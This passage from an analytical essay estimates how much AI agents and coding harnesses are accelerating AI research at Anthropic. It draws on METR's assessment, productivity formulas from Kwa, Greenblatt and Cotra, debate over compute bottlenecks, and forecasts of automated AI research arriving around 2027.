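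A more open-ended project tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. A group of Claude agents that shared their findings recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

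Models are weakest at choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, and Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly. In METR's November tests, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

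### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Claude's share of the code doesn't measure how much faster engineers work. Suppose an engineer used to spend 50 hours a month coding and 50 hours on other work. Claude now writes 80% of the lines, and the engineer writes the rest in 10 hours. If directing and reviewing Claude takes another 20 hours, the month's work takes 80 hours, and the engineer is 1.25 times as fast. Even if directing and reviewing took no time, the engineer would be only 1.67 times as fast.

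The volume of code is more informative, because it counts extra work as well as saved time. Kwa estimates the increase in a researcher's total output, U, as

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.83. The formula assumes that AI doesn't help with anything except code, which makes the estimate low. Kwa also varied how easily coding can substitute for other research work. The estimate stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range, because an eightfold rise in code already limits how extreme the other values can be.

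The estimate is more sensitive to whether a new line is worth as much as an old one. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If that held at Anthropic, the real increase in code would be 4.4-fold, and the researcher speed-up would fall to about 2. Some code would also never have been worth writing by hand. Anthropic's example is more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, which an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. No one would have spent that long on them, so they were worth far less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. Kwa's central guess for the speed-up, after considering these problems, is about 2.5.

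Self-reported gains are higher. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and it has good reason to, because developers in METR's experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Their inexperience with AI explains part of that error, so Anthropic's staff should make a smaller one.

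### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the formula

speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where both inputs are multiples of their old levels. With compute fixed, doubling researchers' output raises the speed by a factor of 1.5, and multiplying it by 10 raises the speed by 3.5. Kwa applies the formula to the 2.83-fold estimate and gets 1.77.

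That figure is probably too high for AI progress as a whole, because progress also depends on larger training runs and more data. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt's best guess is that speeding up labour fourfold would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, while the formula alone gives 2.1. Reducing Kwa's result in the same proportion gives about 1.5. *My picture of the present in AI* follows the same steps from a smaller starting value, and converts a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering into an overall speed-up of 1.15 or 1.2.

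A harness gain shrinks in the same way. Suppose a new harness makes every researcher at a company 20% more productive, which would be a very good result for a harness change. Under the formula, software progress would be about 10% faster and overall progress perhaps 7% faster.

### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead measures how fast the models improve. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data.

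METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated a speed-up of about 2 times, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

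The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choices made in the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, which matters most for the feedback loop.

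Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

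Cotra (2026), who did not take part in METR's assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much research labour would have to increase to double the pace of AI progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, a factor of 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required factor to perhaps 10. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12.

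| Estimate | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | Own output, self-reported | 4 |
| Kwa, July 2026 | Researchers' output, from coding agents alone | 2.5 |
| METR, November 2026 | Speed of model improvement, from all causes | about 2 |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Researchers' speed-up needed for METR's figure | about 10 |

Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's 10 are hard to reconcile, even though newer models came out between the two dates. If researchers were only 2.5 times as productive, algorithms would improve about 1.6 times as fast under Cotra's square-root rule, and overall progress would speed up by less. Either AI helped with much more than coding by the autumn, or something besides AI caused much of the acceleration.

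### Whether computing power explains the difference

Karthik Tadepalli argues that much of the acceleration came from extra computing power. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Suppose both inputs double. Greenblatt's formula then gives

2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2

so software progress doubles with only twice the labour, whereas it would take about 3.5 times the labour if compute stayed fixed. Compute also gets 45% of the credit on a logarithmic scale. Applying that split to METR's 80% leaves AI with 44%, which is in line with the conclusion of Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, that AI's share falls below half.

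METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but this does not answer Tadepalli's objection, which is about compute for experiments. The strength of that objection depends on how much experiment compute Anthropic added. The objection also leaves a large role for AI, because the extra chips would have been less useful without more ideas to test.

The distinction matters for the feedback loop because a company can't speed up the supply of chips by improving its software. If a team's chips can run 20 experiments a month and its agents prepare 60, the other 40 have to wait. The agents can still help by picking the most promising 20 or stopping failing runs early. A harness that catches a bug before a week-long experiment begins may therefore help more than one that writes the code faster.

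Better algorithms could also ease the shortage, according to Forethought. They have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more experiments in each round. METR's analysis of the economics of self-improvement lists data, training compute, compute for running models, and experiments as possible bottlenecks. METR (2026) does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain part of its model is how much a more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms.

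### Forecasts built on the estimate

Four days after METR's report on Anthropic came out, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that its findings were unsurprising and that it was odd so many people thought otherwise. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's doubling and its 80% share for AI, and conclude that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same result (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%.

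All of them now expect an AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their methods give different dates:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending staff's self-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028.
- Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives February 2027. The date moves later when they also require a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

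These methods share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If Tadepalli is right about compute, the 1.7 is too high and most of the dates should move later. One-time harness gains could also mislead a forecaster. Switching from a chat window to an agent that runs code probably raised productivity a lot, but a company can make that switch only once. An extrapolation that includes this gain will overstate later growth unless new models or harnesses bring gains of similar size. But most of the recent growth in code came after the switch, so this objection has limited force.

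Anthropic considers it unlikely that progress will stall. It argues that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, people who spend their time setting directions could each steer far more work, which would still imply compounding acceleration. This explains why each researcher might become much more productive, but it does not show that the gain would keep growing, since Anthropic acknowledges that human review or the supply of chips could become the limit.

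### Temporary aid, lasting source or minor input

Noam Brown of OpenAI expects better models to make today's harnesses unnecessary, and his best argument is that they have already replaced handmade reasoning systems. Even if he is right, harnesses could still matter for long-term progress, because a harness that lasts six months can produce training data, code and algorithms that remain useful after developers delete it. Brown's advice against spending six months on a harness therefore suits a product team better than a company that uses the harness to build its next model.

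Liu expects harnesses to remain a source of progress, because stronger models take over the simple parts of a harness and make more ambitious ones possible. Most research groups also can't afford to train a frontier model, but they can improve a harness. Liu's evidence includes Rethlas, a harness in which one agent writes a proof and another checks it without seeing the reasoning behind it. GPT-5.5 Pro produced a wrong proof of a statement about algebraic groups through its web interface, while GPT-5.5 in Rethlas found a correct one in 44 minutes. A sceptic can object, as with Pharos, that the examples are hand-picked and that the harness may have used more computation.

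Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also suggests that ordinary tests can miss a lot of what a model can do. Drawing partly on work with a custom harness, it tentatively puts the time horizon of public models in March 2026 at between a month and several years on easy-to-check software tasks. METR had measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on its own tasks. The tasks and budgets were very different, so the gap doesn't measure the harness's effect. But optimising code is often easy to check too, so this kind of work could help build the next model.

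Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make the most direct case that harnesses are minor compared with training. They conclude that developers should upgrade the model before adding more agents. They cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process. A strong model did better this way than with processes designed by people, but a medium one did worse. This suggests that an ambitious harness only helps if the model is good enough. However, the proof by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues doesn't quantify the frozen-weight ceiling, so better harnesses may still add a lot to current models.

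Cotra's calculation may understate the importance of harnesses. It divides progress into training compute and better algorithms, with no separate term for the harness. A harness that helps researchers work faster counts only as extra labour, so its contribution could be large without being visible in the total.

METR's assessment has the same limitation, because it estimates the effect of AI as a whole. An experiment could separate the harness's effect from the model's. METR had trouble running a new trial of AI's effect on productivity because developers did not want to work without AI. A company could avoid this problem by letting everyone keep the newest model and randomly assigning teams to a minimal or full harness for several weeks. The company would then compare how many useful experiments each team completed, rather than how much code each team wrote. If the teams with the minimal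 harness kept up, the model would account for nearly all of the current speed-up, apart from what the basic loop and shell provide.
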